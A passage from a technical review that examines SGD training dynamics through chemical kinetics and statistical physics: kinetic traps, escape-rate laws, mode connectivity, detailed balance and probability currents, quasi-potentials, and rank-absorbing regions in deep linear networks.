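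To build a trap, they trained a network at a β high enough to remove one or both features, then lowered β to 0.32 and continued training. They used a dataset of 512 examples, a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 0.08, so a pass through the data took eight steps. They ran each experiment with 50 random seeds.

| Starting point | Time to learn both features |
|---|---|
| Random weights | About 10 passes |
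| Only one feature learned | About 5,500 passes, then an abrupt change |
| Neither feature learned | More than 7,000 passes to learn one, more than 10,000 in total |

The same network at the same settings needed either 80 steps or 44,000, depending on where it started. Randomly initialised networks never entered the trap, so the experiment shows that a trap can hold a network for a long time, but not that ordinary training enters one. Similarly, a chemist who starts with a pure sample of the less stable product can measure how fast it converts to the more stable one, but not how often the reaction produces it.

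Ersoy and Wiesner then varied the learning rate between 0.0005 and 0.005 at a fixed batch size, starting from the one-feature trap. The logarithm of the average escape time was nearly linear in B/η, with R² = 0.991 over five learning rates. From the slope they calculated a barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05. They estimated the barrier along the easiest path at only 0.003, and attributed the fiftyfold difference to the other directions in parameter space.

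### The barrier for one feature

The loss landscape for a single feature is simple enough to work out by hand. Let s be the strength with which the network represents a feature whose strength in the data is 0.8. With three layers, s is the product of three weights. If the layers share the work equally, each weight is s^(1/3), and the weight decay penalty is β/2 × 3s^(2/3). The loss is then

ℓ(s) = ½(s − 0.8)² + (3β/2)s^(2/3)

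If each weight is a small number w, the gain from representing the feature is about 0.8w³, while the penalty is (3β/2)w². The penalty is larger when w is small enough, so s = 0 is a local minimum for every positive β. With two layers, both terms are proportional to w² and there is no barrier.

At any other stationary point the slope is zero, so β = (0.8 − s)s^(1/3). The right side is largest at s = 0.2, where it equals 0.351. For β below 0.351 there are two solutions, the smaller at the top of the barrier and the larger at a second minimum. Substituting this condition into the loss shows that the loss at a stationary point s exceeds the loss at zero by s(0.4 − s). The nonzero minimum therefore has the lower loss when its s exceeds 0.4, which happens when β is below 0.295.

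| β | Barrier out of zero | Loss of the nonzero minimum, relative to zero | Barrier back to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0008 | −0.197 | 0.198 |
| 0.2 | 0.006 | −0.087 | 0.094 |
| 0.295 | 0.022 | 0 | 0.022 |
| 0.32 | 0.028 | +0.020 | 0.009 |
| 0.351 | 0.040 | +0.040 | 0 |

This landscape produces hysteresis. If training starts with the feature learned and β rises slowly without noise, the network keeps the feature until β reaches 0.351, although dropping it gives a lower loss once β exceeds 0.295. If β then falls, the network stays at zero, because zero remains a local minimum however small β becomes.

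With noise, the network can switch much faster in one direction than the other. At β = 0.2 and a temperature of 0.002, the exponential factor in the waiting time is about 24 for learning the feature and about 2 × 10²⁰ for losing it. Here the more stable state is also easy to reach. As β approaches 0.295, the barriers become similar, and the network can get stuck in either state at low temperature.

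### Problems with the fitted barrier

The trap paper prints its loss with (β/2)s^(2/3), omitting the factor of three for depth that its condition for a stationary point requires. The measured thresholds show that the factor belongs in the loss. The features disappeared at β = 0.36 and 0.42, close to the 0.351 and 0.411 that the one-feature formula predicts with the factor. Without the factor, the predicted thresholds would be three times as high. The paper also swaps the labels, attaching the lower threshold to the stronger feature.

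The value of β is a more serious problem, since the text gives 0.32 and a figure caption gives 0.03 for the same runs. At 0.32, the barrier to learning the weaker feature is 0.028, not 0.003, and the one-feature state has the lower loss, so learning that feature would move the network to a less stable state. At 0.03, the two-feature state has the lower loss, but the barrier is only about 0.00002. A barrier of 0.003 corresponds to β ≈ 0.156. Anyone using these numbers would need to recompute them from the loss with the depth factor.

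If β was 0.32, the gap between the fitted and calculated barriers shrinks from fiftyfold to about fivefold. The proposed explanation, curvature in the other directions, still fails because it only multiplies the escape time by a constant. This shifts the line in an Arrhenius plot without changing its slope, and the fitted barrier was derived from that slope. An error in the temperature scale is one possible cause of the gap. Ersoy and Wiesner estimated that scale from the trace of the gradient covariance, which adds up the noise in all directions. If the noise along the escape path was weaker than this estimate suggests, the fitted barrier would be too high in the same proportion.

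The waiting times are also hard to reconcile. A lower learning rate both lowers the temperature and slows all movement. The highest rate in the Arrhenius experiment was one-sixteenth of the rate in the trap runs, so if the trap was the same, the wait of 5,500 passes should have grown to at least 88,000.

Batch noise also vanishes at the bottom of the one-feature trap. The gradient for each of the three weights is the error multiplied by the other two weights, so when all three are zero, every example has a zero gradient. SGD would stay there forever, so a real escape needs some remnant of the missing feature. A later section discusses a related theorem about which changes of rank SGD can make.

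In another experiment, the network trained on 25 examples, and test error fell sharply only after about 1,500 passes. A barrier is unlikely to have caused this delay. With β = 0.0025, the barrier for a feature of strength 0.8 would be about 10⁻⁸, and a batch of 64 would contain the whole dataset unless it repeated examples at random. Slow descent alone could explain the delay, because the gradient is tiny when the weights are small.

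### Escape rates that depend on a ratio of losses

The straight line in the Arrhenius plot also doesn't establish that the Arrhenius law is the right one. Because SGD's noise is proportional to the loss, Mori and colleagues rewrote its dynamics in a different clock, which runs faster where the loss is high. In that clock the noise no longer depends on the loss, and the network moves down the slope of log L instead of L. Near a minimum with loss L₀, separated from other minima by a pass with loss L_s, the escape rate is then

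k ≈ [√(h₀·h_b)/2π] · (L_s/L₀)^−(B/(ηh₀) + 1 − n/2)

where h₀ and h_b are the curvatures along the escape path and n is the number of sharp directions at the minimum. The escape rate is a power of the ratio of the two losses, whereas Kramers' rate depends exponentially on their difference.

With B = 10, η = 0.01, h₀ = 95.6 and n = 9, the exponent is about −7. A pass 0.01 above the minimum then multiplies the escape time by about 2 if the minimum has loss 0.1, and by about 124 if it has loss 0.01. The formula also implies that sharp minima, and minima with many sharp directions, are less stable. SGD never escapes a minimum with zero loss, which is consistent with the noise vanishing there. Kramers' formula with a fixed temperature ignores this.

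This result is a power law in the loss ratio, not in the learning rate as *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes it. The learning rate appears in the exponent as B/η, so at a fixed minimum the logarithm of the escape time is linear in B/η, as the Arrhenius law also predicts. Ersoy and Wiesner's R² of 0.991 is therefore consistent with both laws. Telling them apart would require comparing minima with equal barriers but different losses.

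Mori and colleagues tested their formula on a network with ten hidden units that sorted images of handwritten digits into odd and even. They trained it to a loss of about 0.035, restarted SGD with a batch size of 10 and measured how long the loss took to exceed various thresholds, averaging over 100 runs. The average times followed a power law with the predicted exponent when n was 9, a value they chose to fit the data, although the measured curvatures suggested about 10. Runs could reach these thresholds without crossing into another valley.

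### Low passes between good solutions

A drawing of two valleys can leave out low passes between them. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, looked for such passes between image classifiers trained from different random starts. They used a method from chemistry that places a chain of intermediate networks between two solutions and moves the chain towards lower loss. For the 56-layer ResNet-56, the training loss was 0.0022 at the solutions and 0.0141 at the highest point of the path, compared with 2.3 for an untrained network. The true pass may be lower still, since the method gives only an upper bound on its height.

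Spare capacity helps explain why the barriers between minima are low. When two hidden units swap roles in a network that needs both, the network must pass through settings that make errors. A third unit can stand in for one of them during the swap, so the loss need not rise. Draxler and colleagues describe earlier work in which a network with three hidden units had high barriers, which disappeared as units were added. Chen and colleagues' 18-parameter network and the 170-parameter networks in the trap experiment may therefore have higher barriers than large networks do.

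*Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) introduces a method that reliably finds low-loss paths between independently trained networks, and suggests that all solutions found by SGD may belong to one connected region. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) links these paths to symmetries, which are changes to the parameters that leave the loss the same.

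These paths do not rule out kinetic trapping, because they connect networks that are already good solutions and do not show that a path from a poor solution to a better one also stays low. A low pass can also be a large obstacle if escape depends on the ratio of the losses. The pass for ResNet-56 is only 0.012 above the solutions but has 6.4 times their loss. A network with a single convolutional layer had a loss of 0.543 at its solutions and 0.638 at the pass, a difference of 0.095 but a ratio of 1.2. The small network therefore has the higher barrier under a law based on differences but the lower one under a law based on ratios.

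A level path can also be hard to cross because it is narrow. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, model this with the loss ½g(y)x², where y is the position along the path and x is the position across it. The loss is zero everywhere on the path, but the walls are steeper where g is larger. Noise keeps pushing the network up the walls, which push it back along the path towards places where they are less steep. Averaging over x gives a free energy of (T/2)·ln g(y). The paper prints T·ln g(y), which is twice as large, because it drops the ½ when taking the derivative.

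Such an entropic barrier is proportional to T, so T cancels in the Boltzmann weight. In uniform noise, each direction across the path makes the path's narrowest part less probable by a factor of √(g_middle/g_end). If 100 directions are each 10 percent steeper in the middle, the combined factor is about 117, and with 1,000 such directions it is about 5 × 10²⁰. Raising the learning rate would speed up movement in general but would not change either factor. An Arrhenius plot would therefore give a barrier of zero, even though the network almost never crosses the passage.

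To measure this in real networks, Di Carlo and colleagues found low-loss paths between image classifiers and estimated the curvature along them. The curvature rose sharply away from both ends, even where the loss stayed flat. They then started networks partway along a path and trained them with SGD, returning the parameters to the path after every 15 steps. The networks moved towards the nearer end, in one case even though the loss increased on the way. They moved faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as expected of a force proportional to temperature.

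In a separate experiment, networks shared the first part of their training and then saw the data in different orders. The loss barrier between their final solutions shrank as the shared part grew, but the bump in curvature lasted longer. This suggests that narrow passages matter more late in training. The evidence covers only the paths the search methods found, and SGD moved away in other directions when it was not regularly returned to the path.

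### Waiting times and competing routes

A long plateau can come from either a barrier or a shallow slope. One way to distinguish them is to repeat a run with many random seeds and compare how long each run takes to leave the plateau. If the network descends a slope, these waits should be similar. If it depends on a rare crossing that is equally likely at every step, the waits should follow an exponential distribution, in which some runs escape almost at once and others take several times the average. Dong tested this in small transformers, with 60 seeds per setting. In easy tasks the waits differed by only about 7 percent. As the tasks became harder, the waits spread out until their distribution was close to exponential.

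In those hard cases, the rate also rose roughly in proportion to the number of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pick out earlier tokens. This would be expected if each head gave the rare event another chance to occur. Random crossings can therefore occur even though SGD's noise failed Dong's test for a temperature. The exponential distribution requires a rare event with a steady rate, but that rate need not follow the Arrhenius equation.

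The same experiments contain a case of kinetic control. In the task, certain tokens were the sum of the K tokens before them, modulo 64. Dong expected the learning time to grow with K, but networks learned the task faster at K = 4 than at K = 3, in 1,175 steps compared with 1,738. Dong first hypothesized "Ostwald staging", a rare use of Ostwald's name in research on network training, in which a partial sum would be a metastable intermediate. Dong probed every partial sum during training, and none of the eight runs plateaued at a partial sum. Accuracy on partial sums peaked at 3 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for guessing.

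The networks learned the true sum at K = 2, but from K = 3 upwards they learned a shortcut. When two tokens in a row are sums, the second equals twice the first minus the token K + 1 places back, so a network needs only two tokens whatever K is. The shortcut fails whenever the preceding token is not a sum. With the shortcut, learning times stopped growing with K. Learning took 962 steps at K = 6, whereas Dong estimated that the true sum would have taken about 300,000.

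Dong compares the shortcut to a kinetic product and the true sum to a thermodynamic product. The kinetic comparison has good support, because the networks learned the shortcut, which was easier but less accurate. The thermodynamic comparison would need evidence that the true sum is more stable and that networks switch to it from the shortcut when training continues. The rejection of Ostwald staging is also narrow, since it covers only partial sums in one artificial task.

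## Detailed balance and the long-run behaviour of SGD

Calling one solution the thermodynamic product of training assumes that SGD, given unlimited time, would favour more stable solutions. Molecules in a closed flask behave this way because they satisfy detailed balance, which SGD generally breaks. SGD can still reach a steady state, but that state may depend on how fast the network moves between solutions as well as on how stable they are.

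### A steady state with a current

Suppose that a system jumps at random among three states, A, B and C. Let p_A be the probability that it is in A, and k_AB its rate of jumping from A to B, in jumps per second. The flow from A to B is then p_A·k_AB. A distribution is stationary if the total flow into each state equals the total flow out of it. Detailed balance requires more, because the flows between every pair of states must cancel separately:

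p_A·k_AB = p_B·k_BA

Detailed balance guarantees stationarity, because flows that cancel between each pair of states also cancel in total. The converse fails for the invented rates in this table, which have a stationary distribution that violates detailed balance. Clockwise means from A to B to C and back to A.

| Link | Clockwise rate | Anticlockwise rate | Clockwise jumps in 63 seconds | Anticlockwise jumps in 63 seconds |
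|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 2 | 1 | 50 | 22 |
| B–C | 2 | 1 | 44 | 16 |
| C–A | 8 | 4 | 128 | 100 |

In a three-state cycle, the weight of a state is the sum of three products, one for each way the other two states can reach it. State A has a weight of 25, because B and C can both jump to it directly (1 × 8), B can go through C (2 × 8), or C can go through B (1 × 1). The weights of B and C are 22 and 16, so A, B and C have probabilities of about 40, 35 and 25 percent.

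These shares never change. In 63 seconds, 150 jumps enter A on average and 150 leave it. But every link has 28 more clockwise jumps than anticlockwise ones, and this current persists. A chemical cycle of this kind needs a continuing supply of energy, such as light or fuel.

We can test for detailed balance using only the rates. If we multiply the balance equations for the three links, the probabilities cancel, so the product of the clockwise rates must equal the product of the anticlockwise rates. Here the products are 32 and 4, so no set of probabilities could satisfy detailed balance. We can't run this test using only the share of probability in each state. If every clockwise rate were 2 and every anticlockwise rate 1, each state would hold one third of the probability, just as it would if all six rates were equal and detailed balance held.

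### What chemists infer from detailed balance

If the rate from C to A were 1 instead of 8, both products would equal 4. The cycle would then satisfy detailed balance, with shares in the ratio 1:2:4.

In this equilibrium version, the ratio of two states' probabilities equals the ratio of the rates between them. Each state therefore has a definite free energy, and every route between two states gives the same free-energy difference. In the driven cycle, the clockwise rate is twice the anticlockwise rate on every link. If the same rule held there, B would be twice as probable as A, C twice as probable as B, and A twice as probable as C, which no set of free energies can satisfy.

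Detailed balance also lets a chemist who knows the shares of two states and the rate in one direction calculate the rate in the other. In the driven cycle, the shares of A and B are 25:22 and the rate from A to B is 2, so a chemist assuming detailed balance would calculate a return rate of about 2.3, but the true rate is 1.

A catalyst speeds up a reaction and its reverse by the same factor. In the equilibrium version, a catalyst that multiplies both A–B rates by ten leaves the shares at 1:2:4. In the driven cycle, it changes them from 40, 35 and 25 percent to 28, 49 and 23 percent, so B overtakes A as the most common state.

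The distinction between kinetic and thermodynamic control depends on that last property. At equilibrium, the barrier heights cancel out of the final product ratio, so reaction rates no longer affect it after a long enough wait. In a driven system the barrier heights do not cancel, and reaction rates affect the ratio however long one waits. Starting one flask from each pure product would still show whether the final mixture depends on its starting point, but if both flasks reached the same ratio, that would no longer show that stability had determined it.

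### How batch noise breaks the balance

In a liquid, the same molecular collisions both slow a particle and push it around at random, so the strength of the random pushes is tied to the friction. SGD has no such link, because its downhill drift comes from the average gradient over all examples and its noise comes from the differences between the examples' gradients.

Adhikari, Kabakçıoğlu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium*, describe many SGD runs as a flow of probability through parameter space. The current at each setting of the parameters is

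J = −η·P·∇L − ∇·(D·P)

Here P is the probability density, η the learning rate, L the loss, and D half the covariance of the random part of one step. The first term moves runs downhill and the second spreads them out. In a stationary state, as much probability flows into every region as out of it. Equilibrium also requires the flow J to be zero everywhere. For the Boltzmann distribution, J is zero only if D is the same in every direction and at every point.

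Noise that differs between directions does not always produce a current. In a valley, the network's long-run variance along a direction is proportional to the noise variance in that direction divided by the curvature h. The outcome depends on how the noise lines up with the curvature:

| Noise variance | Long-run variance of the parameters | Current |
|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | Proportional to 1/h, as in a Boltzmann distribution | None |
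| Proportional to h | Equal in all directions | None |
| Proportional to h² | Proportional to h | None |
| Strongest at an angle to the steep and shallow directions | Tilted | Circulates |

The circulation arises, for example, when noise kicks the network diagonally in a valley with one steep and one shallow direction. After a kick, the network slides back quickly along the steep direction and slowly along the shallow one, so it returns by a different route. A kick in the opposite direction produces a loop that rotates the same way.

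Itin (2026), in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, proved a general version for a model with quadratic valleys and weight vectors of fixed length. After a suitable change of coordinates, the stationary state is reversible exactly when the curvature and noise matrices commute, that is, when they share the same axes. Mori and colleagues' approximation, in which noise near a minimum is proportional to curvature, meets this condition. Under that approximation, SGD has no probability current inside a valley, but its stationary distribution is still not Boltzmann because it spreads equally along steep and shallow directions.

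Noise can also drive a current if its strength differs between places with equal loss, because the network tends to climb where the noise is strong and slide back where it is weak. If the strength depends only on the loss, the current can be zero, although the shares no longer follow the Boltzmann formula. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) finds that, in linear regression without a penalty on large weights, the steady state of SGD changes from equilibrium to nonequilibrium at the point where the model becomes complex enough to fit every training example.

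### Measuring currents in networks

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, argued that deep networks have such currents. In small image classifiers, the rank of the gradient noise was only 0.3 to 2 percent of the number of parameters, so at any moment the noise moved the network in a small fraction of the possible directions. They defined a potential from SGD's stationary distribution and proved that it equals the loss only if the noise is equal in all directions. Otherwise, the points where SGD is most likely to end up are not the minima of the loss.

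Their second result, that the most likely paths form closed loops, assumes that the circulating part of the motion has no sources or sinks. This is true in a quadratic valley with constant noise but is an extra assumption elsewhere. To look for loops, they trained a small network for 100,000 passes through the data and recorded its weights after each pass. The changes in the weights contained slow oscillations, and the weights remained correlated over long periods. A slow drift along a flat valley could leave similar traces, so this evidence for loops is indirect.

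Adhikari and colleagues measured the circulation. For each pair of parameters, they added up the area that the path swept out around the minimum, counting anticlockwise movement as positive and clockwise as negative. At equilibrium this area averages zero, while a current makes it grow in proportion to the number of steps. They used a 7-parameter network that fitted a curve to 200 points and a 490-parameter linear classifier of handwritten digits. In runs of 10 million to 100 million steps, the measured currents in both models were close to the calculated values.

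They also tested a fluctuation theorem, which relates the probability of a stretch of motion to the probability of its reverse. In the driven cycle, clockwise loops are 32/4 = 8 times as common as anticlockwise ones. The logarithm of this ratio, about 2.1, is the entropy production σ of one clockwise loop, and an anticlockwise loop has −2.1. In general, stretches with entropy production −σ are exp(−σ) times as common as stretches with +σ, and the average of exp(−σ) over all stretches is exactly 1. The measured average was within 0.02 percent of 1 for the curve-fitting network and within 2 percent for the digit classifier. The theorem follows from the equations for the current, so this agreement mainly confirms that those equations describe SGD well near a minimum.

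*Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent* (Yaida, 2018) derives a relation between the strength of SGD's noise and its fluctuations that researchers can use to check whether training has become stationary. Adhikari and colleagues obtained the same relation for a steady state with currents, so a network that satisfies it need not be at equilibrium.

Both test networks are tiny, and the measurements concern movement around a single minimum. Itin tested larger convolutional networks for image classification, using a quantity that changes sign when two consecutive parameter settings are swapped. The quantity is the change in curvature between the two settings, multiplied twice by the step between them. It would average zero if training looked statistically the same forwards and backwards in time. Itin found nonzero averages, although a slow drift during the measurement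 could have contributed to them. An average of zero would not prove equilibrium, because the quantity is always zero when the curvature is constant.

### Batches drawn with and without replacement

The steady state also depends on how the program draws batches, which many descriptions of SGD leave out. It can draw each batch independently from the whole dataset, so an example may appear in consecutive batches, or it can shuffle the data and work through it, so each example appears once per pass. Adhikari and colleagues call these methods sampling with and without replacement.

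When SGD samples batches without replacement, the noise almost cancels over a pass. If the parameters stayed still, the batch gradients would add up to the gradient of the whole dataset, whatever the order. The cancellation is incomplete because the parameters move a little between batches. In both test networks, the typical distance from the center of the distribution was about 100 times smaller without replacement. The center also shifted slightly, because over a whole pass SGD follows a modified loss. Currents remained in both cases. A formula for SGD's temperature that assumes independent batches may therefore greatly overestimate the noise in a program that shuffles its data.

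Adhikari and colleagues used this result to build a better sampler for Bayesian posteriors. The usual method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, adds noise of equal strength in every direction, which outweighs the batch noise when the learning rate is small. Their variant draws batches without replacement, adds the equal-strength noise after each pass through the data and corrects for the shifted center. On a three-parameter model with a known posterior, halving the learning rate reduced the usual method's divergence from the posterior by a factor of 4 and the new method's by a factor of 64. Without the correction, the new method was only slightly better than the usual one. The correction requires an additional gradient, and they had no efficient way to estimate it for large networks.

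### Gas laws without equilibrium

Some thermodynamic formulas describe SGD's steady state well. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale signals so that multiplying the preceding weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged. In such a scale-invariant network, the loss depends on the direction of the weight vector but not on its length r. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* derives an ideal gas law for these networks,

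pV = RT

where the pressure p is the weight decay, the volume V is r²/2, and R is (d − 1)/2 for a network with d parameters. T is a temperature calculated from the learning rate, the weight decay and the noise.

The derivation assumes Gaussian noise, steps small enough to treat training as continuous, and noise that is equally strong in every direction and everywhere on the sphere of weight directions. Under these assumptions, the stationary distribution is a Boltzmann distribution on the loss. For real networks, the paper replaces the equal-noise assumption with the weaker one that the total noise variance stays constant. An unknown potential then replaces the loss as the energy, so two of the theory's four main predictions cannot be tested directly.

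The experiments tested the other two on a narrow version of the image classifier ResNet-18, with 43,692 parameters, trained for a million steps. The length of the weight vector followed the theory closely except at high learning rates and strong weight decay. The second prediction concerns the entropy S of the stationary distribution and resembles the Maxwell relations of thermodynamics:

∂S/∂log η − ∂S/∂log λ_wd = (d − 1)/2

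Here λ_wd is the strength of weight decay, and each derivative holds the other setting fixed. The two sides agreed to within about 3 percent. However, the total noise variance changed with the learning rate and weight decay.

Itin explains this agreement without assuming equilibrium. If one doubles the learning rate, halves the weight decay and starts from weights √2 times as long, the same batches produce exactly the same path, scaled up by √2. The longer weight vector moves on a larger sphere, which raises the entropy by (d − 1)/2 times log 2. This is the Maxwell relation, and it holds for any pair of matching stationary states, with or without currents.

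The prediction about the length of the weight vector does not require equilibrium either. In a scale-invariant network the gradient is perpendicular to the weights, so every SGD step lengthens the vector, and weight decay shortens it. The two effects must balance on average in any stationary state. The two predictions that hold in real networks would therefore hold even if SGD never satisfied detailed balance. Only a simulation with three parameters and artificial noise supports the other predictions, such as the minimisation of a free energy.

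### A tempered posterior around a solution

SGD could break detailed balance and still be close to a Bayesian learner. A tempered posterior changes the weight of the data by a factor β:

tempered posterior(w) ∝ exp(−β·n·L(w)) × prior(w)

When β is 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and a smaller β corresponds to a higher temperature. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes how researchers can estimate the learning coefficient λ by sampling at β = 1/log n, where the average of n·L exceeds its minimum by about λ·log n.

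*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the standard argument that SGD samples a tempered posterior, with an effective temperature set by the learning rate and batch size. The argument relies on small steps, batches much smaller than the dataset, and a gradient covariance that changes slowly with the parameters. But a slowly changing covariance can still differ between directions, in which case SGD does not sample a Boltzmann distribution on the loss.

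Even if the argument held, tempering would not explain why Chen and colleagues' networks stayed at the pentagon. The factor β acts like changing the number of data points from n to βn. Their formula puts the switch to the hexagon at 601 data points, so with n = 1,000 a tempered posterior would favor the pentagon only if β were below about 0.6. But the weak SGD noise in their runs corresponds to a β well above 1, at least along the sixth bias, which favors the hexagon even more strongly than no tempering would.

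In the porous-material theory of Hennick and De Baerdemacker, the temperature depends on the region. They start from the finding that, late in training, the distance a network travels grows more slowly than the square root of time, unlike in ordinary diffusion. Their diffusion coefficient is

D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s)

Here ξ is the length scale at which one measures the motion, and d_s describes how fast a run spreads through the parameter settings it can reach. In a region where D is nearly constant, the steady state is proportional to exp(−L/D), with the time units chosen to remove a constant, so D acts as that region's temperature.

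The derivation assumes that batches are large enough to keep the noise from dominating, that a single diffusion coefficient applies in all directions, that the learning coefficient is constant within the region, and that a steady state exists. Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge that noise might instead sustain a steady state with probability currents, but they leave that case to future work, so their result does not show that SGD's currents are negligible.

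They tested the theory by training many copies of a network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, and compared the solutions with samples from the posterior. SGD ended in one cluster of solutions more often than the posterior predicted, but after the correction for accessibility the shares matched almost exactly, with a divergence of 0.009. This agreement is partly due to fitting, because they chose ξ = 0.5 by comparing the predicted and observed distributions. The test also compares shares between clusters, whereas the derivation describes only the distribution inside one region. They also explain the formula as giving faster diffusion where λ is low, but this requires ξ to be above 1, and at the fitted value of 0.5 the formula gives faster diffusion where λ is high.

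### The quasi-potential

When probability currents flow, differences in free energy no longer determine the long-run shares of different solutions. For small learning rates, the quasi-potential determines them instead. Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell developed the theory for systems with weak noise, and Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues extended it to SGD's discrete steps in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (2024).

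The theory gives every path through parameter space a cost, which measures how hard the noise must push to make the network follow it. If the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction, a network moving with velocity v pays

|v + ∇L|²/(2σ²)

per unit of time. Rolling downhill is free, because v is then −∇L. Climbing back along the same route at the same speed costs 2|∇L|²/σ² per unit of time, which adds up to 2ΔL/σ² for a climb of height ΔL. The quasi-potential from one solution to another is the cost of the cheapest path between them. SGD makes that transition with a probability of roughly exp(−cost/η), so the learning rate η acts as a temperature.

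To find a solution's long-run share, Azizian and colleagues take the set of routes that leads from all the other solutions to it at the lowest total cost. That total is the solution's energy E, and its share is proportional to exp(−E/η). The calculation is the same as for the driven cycle, except that it adds costs instead of multiplying rates. It needs only the lowest-cost set of routes because that set outweighs all the others when the learning rate is small.

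If the noise has the same variance in every direction and at every point, E equals 2L/σ² plus a constant, and the long-run distribution follows the Boltzmann formula. Otherwise, the solution with the lowest energy need not have the lowest loss. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.2, solution B has a loss of 0, and the pass between them has a loss of 1. With σ² = 1 everywhere, the energy barrier is 1.6 from A and 2.0 from B. At η = 0.1, SGD then favors B by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. If the noise variance is twice as large on B's side of the pass, the barrier from B falls to 1.0, and SGD favors A by a factor of e⁶, or about 400.

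The loss is the same in both cases, so the preferred solution depends on the optimiser, unlike the Bayes-favored phase. For example, drawing batches without replacement would change the noise and could change the ranking of solutions. Azizian and colleagues' potential is closely related to the one Chaudhari and Soatto defined from the stationary distribution. *Quasi-potential as an implicit regularizer for the loss function* (2019) shows that Chaudhari and Soatto's potential becomes a quasi-potential as the learning rate tends to zero.

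A quasi-potential replaces only part of the free energy, because it leaves out the width of each valley. With equal noise, a solution's long-run probability contains a factor of about η^λ for the volume around it, just as its posterior probability contains n^(−λ). As η tends to zero, this factor matters less compared with exp(−E/η), and the theorem omits it. But two solutions with equal energies can have very different long-run probabilities if their learning coefficients λ differ.

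SGD may also take a very long time to reach the predicted distribution. In the example with equal noise, leaving A at η = 0.1 takes about e¹⁶, or nine million, attempts. Halving the learning rate squares that number, to about 79 trillion. The theory becomes more accurate as the learning rate falls, but the time needed grows exponentially.

Azizian and colleagues also assume that noise acts in every direction at every point. Batch noise alone cannot satisfy this assumption in a network with more parameters than training examples, because N examples produce noise in at most N − 1 independent directions. If there is no noise in the direction of an exit, the barrier to leaving can be infinite, and the long-run outcome may then depend on where the run started. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* reports this kind of failure, known as broken ergodicity, in diagonal linear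 networks, simple models for which SGD's stationary distribution is known exactly.

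## Transitions that SGD makes in one direction only

Thermodynamic control requires reversible reactions, because products reach their equilibrium proportions only by converting into one another. Detailed balance makes every reaction reversible in principle, but some SGD transitions may be irreversible because batch noise can vanish at some solutions. Mathematicians call a region absorbing if a random process can enter it but never leave. A molecule behind a high barrier eventually escapes, and heating speeds its escape, but a process in an absorbing region stays there however long it runs.

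### The rank theorem

In *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, Wang and Jacot (2023) proved that SGD has absorbing regions in deep linear networks, the kind of network that Ersoy and Wiesner trapped. The rank of the matrix such a network computes is the number of independent features it represents. The task is matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a matrix from the known ones, assuming the full matrix has low rank. Each SGD step uses one known entry, drawn at random with replacement, and the loss includes weight decay.

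As in the one-feature landscape of the trap experiment, a network with three or more layers can have separate local minima of different ranks. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, calculated the curvatures that explain this. If weight decay has strength β and a solution lacks a feature of strength s, the lowest curvature in the directions that would add the feature is 2(β − s) with two layers, so the network can move downhill towards learning any feature stronger than the weight decay. With three layers, the lowest curvature is 2β regardless of the data.

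The theorem concerns a region B_r around the solutions of rank r or less. In this region the weights are bounded, the layers share the work almost equally, and any features beyond the r-th are close to zero. If weight decay is weak enough, and the learning rate η is small enough for that weight decay, a step that starts in B_r also ends in B_r, whichever entry SGD draws. From any starting point outside, the chance of being in B_r after T steps is at least

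(r/d)^T

where d is the smaller dimension of the matrix and T is roughly 1/(η × weight decay), apart from logarithmic factors. SGD keeps getting new chances, so it eventually enters B_r with probability one.

This holds for every r ≥ 1, so SGD ends in B_1 even when fitting the known entries requires a higher rank. The theorem does not prove that SGD then loses the last feature too.

### Why a lost feature stays lost

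The one-feature network from the trap experiment shows the idea of the proof. Each of its three layers has the same weight w, so the output is w³x for an input x. For an example with correct output y, one SGD step changes the weight to

w × [1 − ηβ + η·w·(xy − x²w³)]

The term ηβ is weight decay, which shrinks w by the same fraction at every step. The other term comes from the data and contains an extra factor of w, so when w is small, an example enlarges w only if xy·w exceeds β. If xy is never above 2 and β is 0.1, every example shrinks any positive w below 0.05. The random choice of example then affects only how fast w shrinks.

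In a two-layer network, the corresponding factor is 1 − ηβ + η(xy − x²w²). An example with xy above β can enlarge w no matter how small w is, so the lost feature can return unless w is exactly zero.

The noise weakens in the same way. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) derives its strength for each feature. If a feature becomes ten times weaker, the standard deviation of its noise falls by a factor of 10 in a two-layer network and about 22 in a three-layer one. The networks studied had no weight decay to hold weak features down, and SGD increased their rank in stages, learning the strongest features first. SGD therefore has no general tendency to avoid higher ranks. The theorem excludes only a return from the region where weight decay outweighs the data.

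Langevin dynamics has no such region, because its added noise is just as strong when w is zero and can always push the weight back up. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) found a similar contrast in networks with duplicated units, where plain SGD kept the copies identical, while added noise or dropout let them diverge. In simple feed-forward networks, one step of noise about 1 percent as large as the gradient was enough for the copies to start diverging. Vision transformers also left the region where the copies are identical but stayed close to it.

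A drop in rank needs an unusual run of batches. If SGD happens to draw entries from the same r columns for T steps in a row, weight decay shrinks the weights for the other columns almost to zero. For a matrix with ten columns, the chance of drawing from the same five for 1,000 steps is about 10⁻³⁰¹. Wang and Jacot acknowledge that the average wait for such a run can be absurdly long. They also note that most programs shuffle the data, which limits the run to a single pass. Shuffling makes B_r harder to enter but no easier to leave, because the proof that SGD stays inside covers every possible draw.
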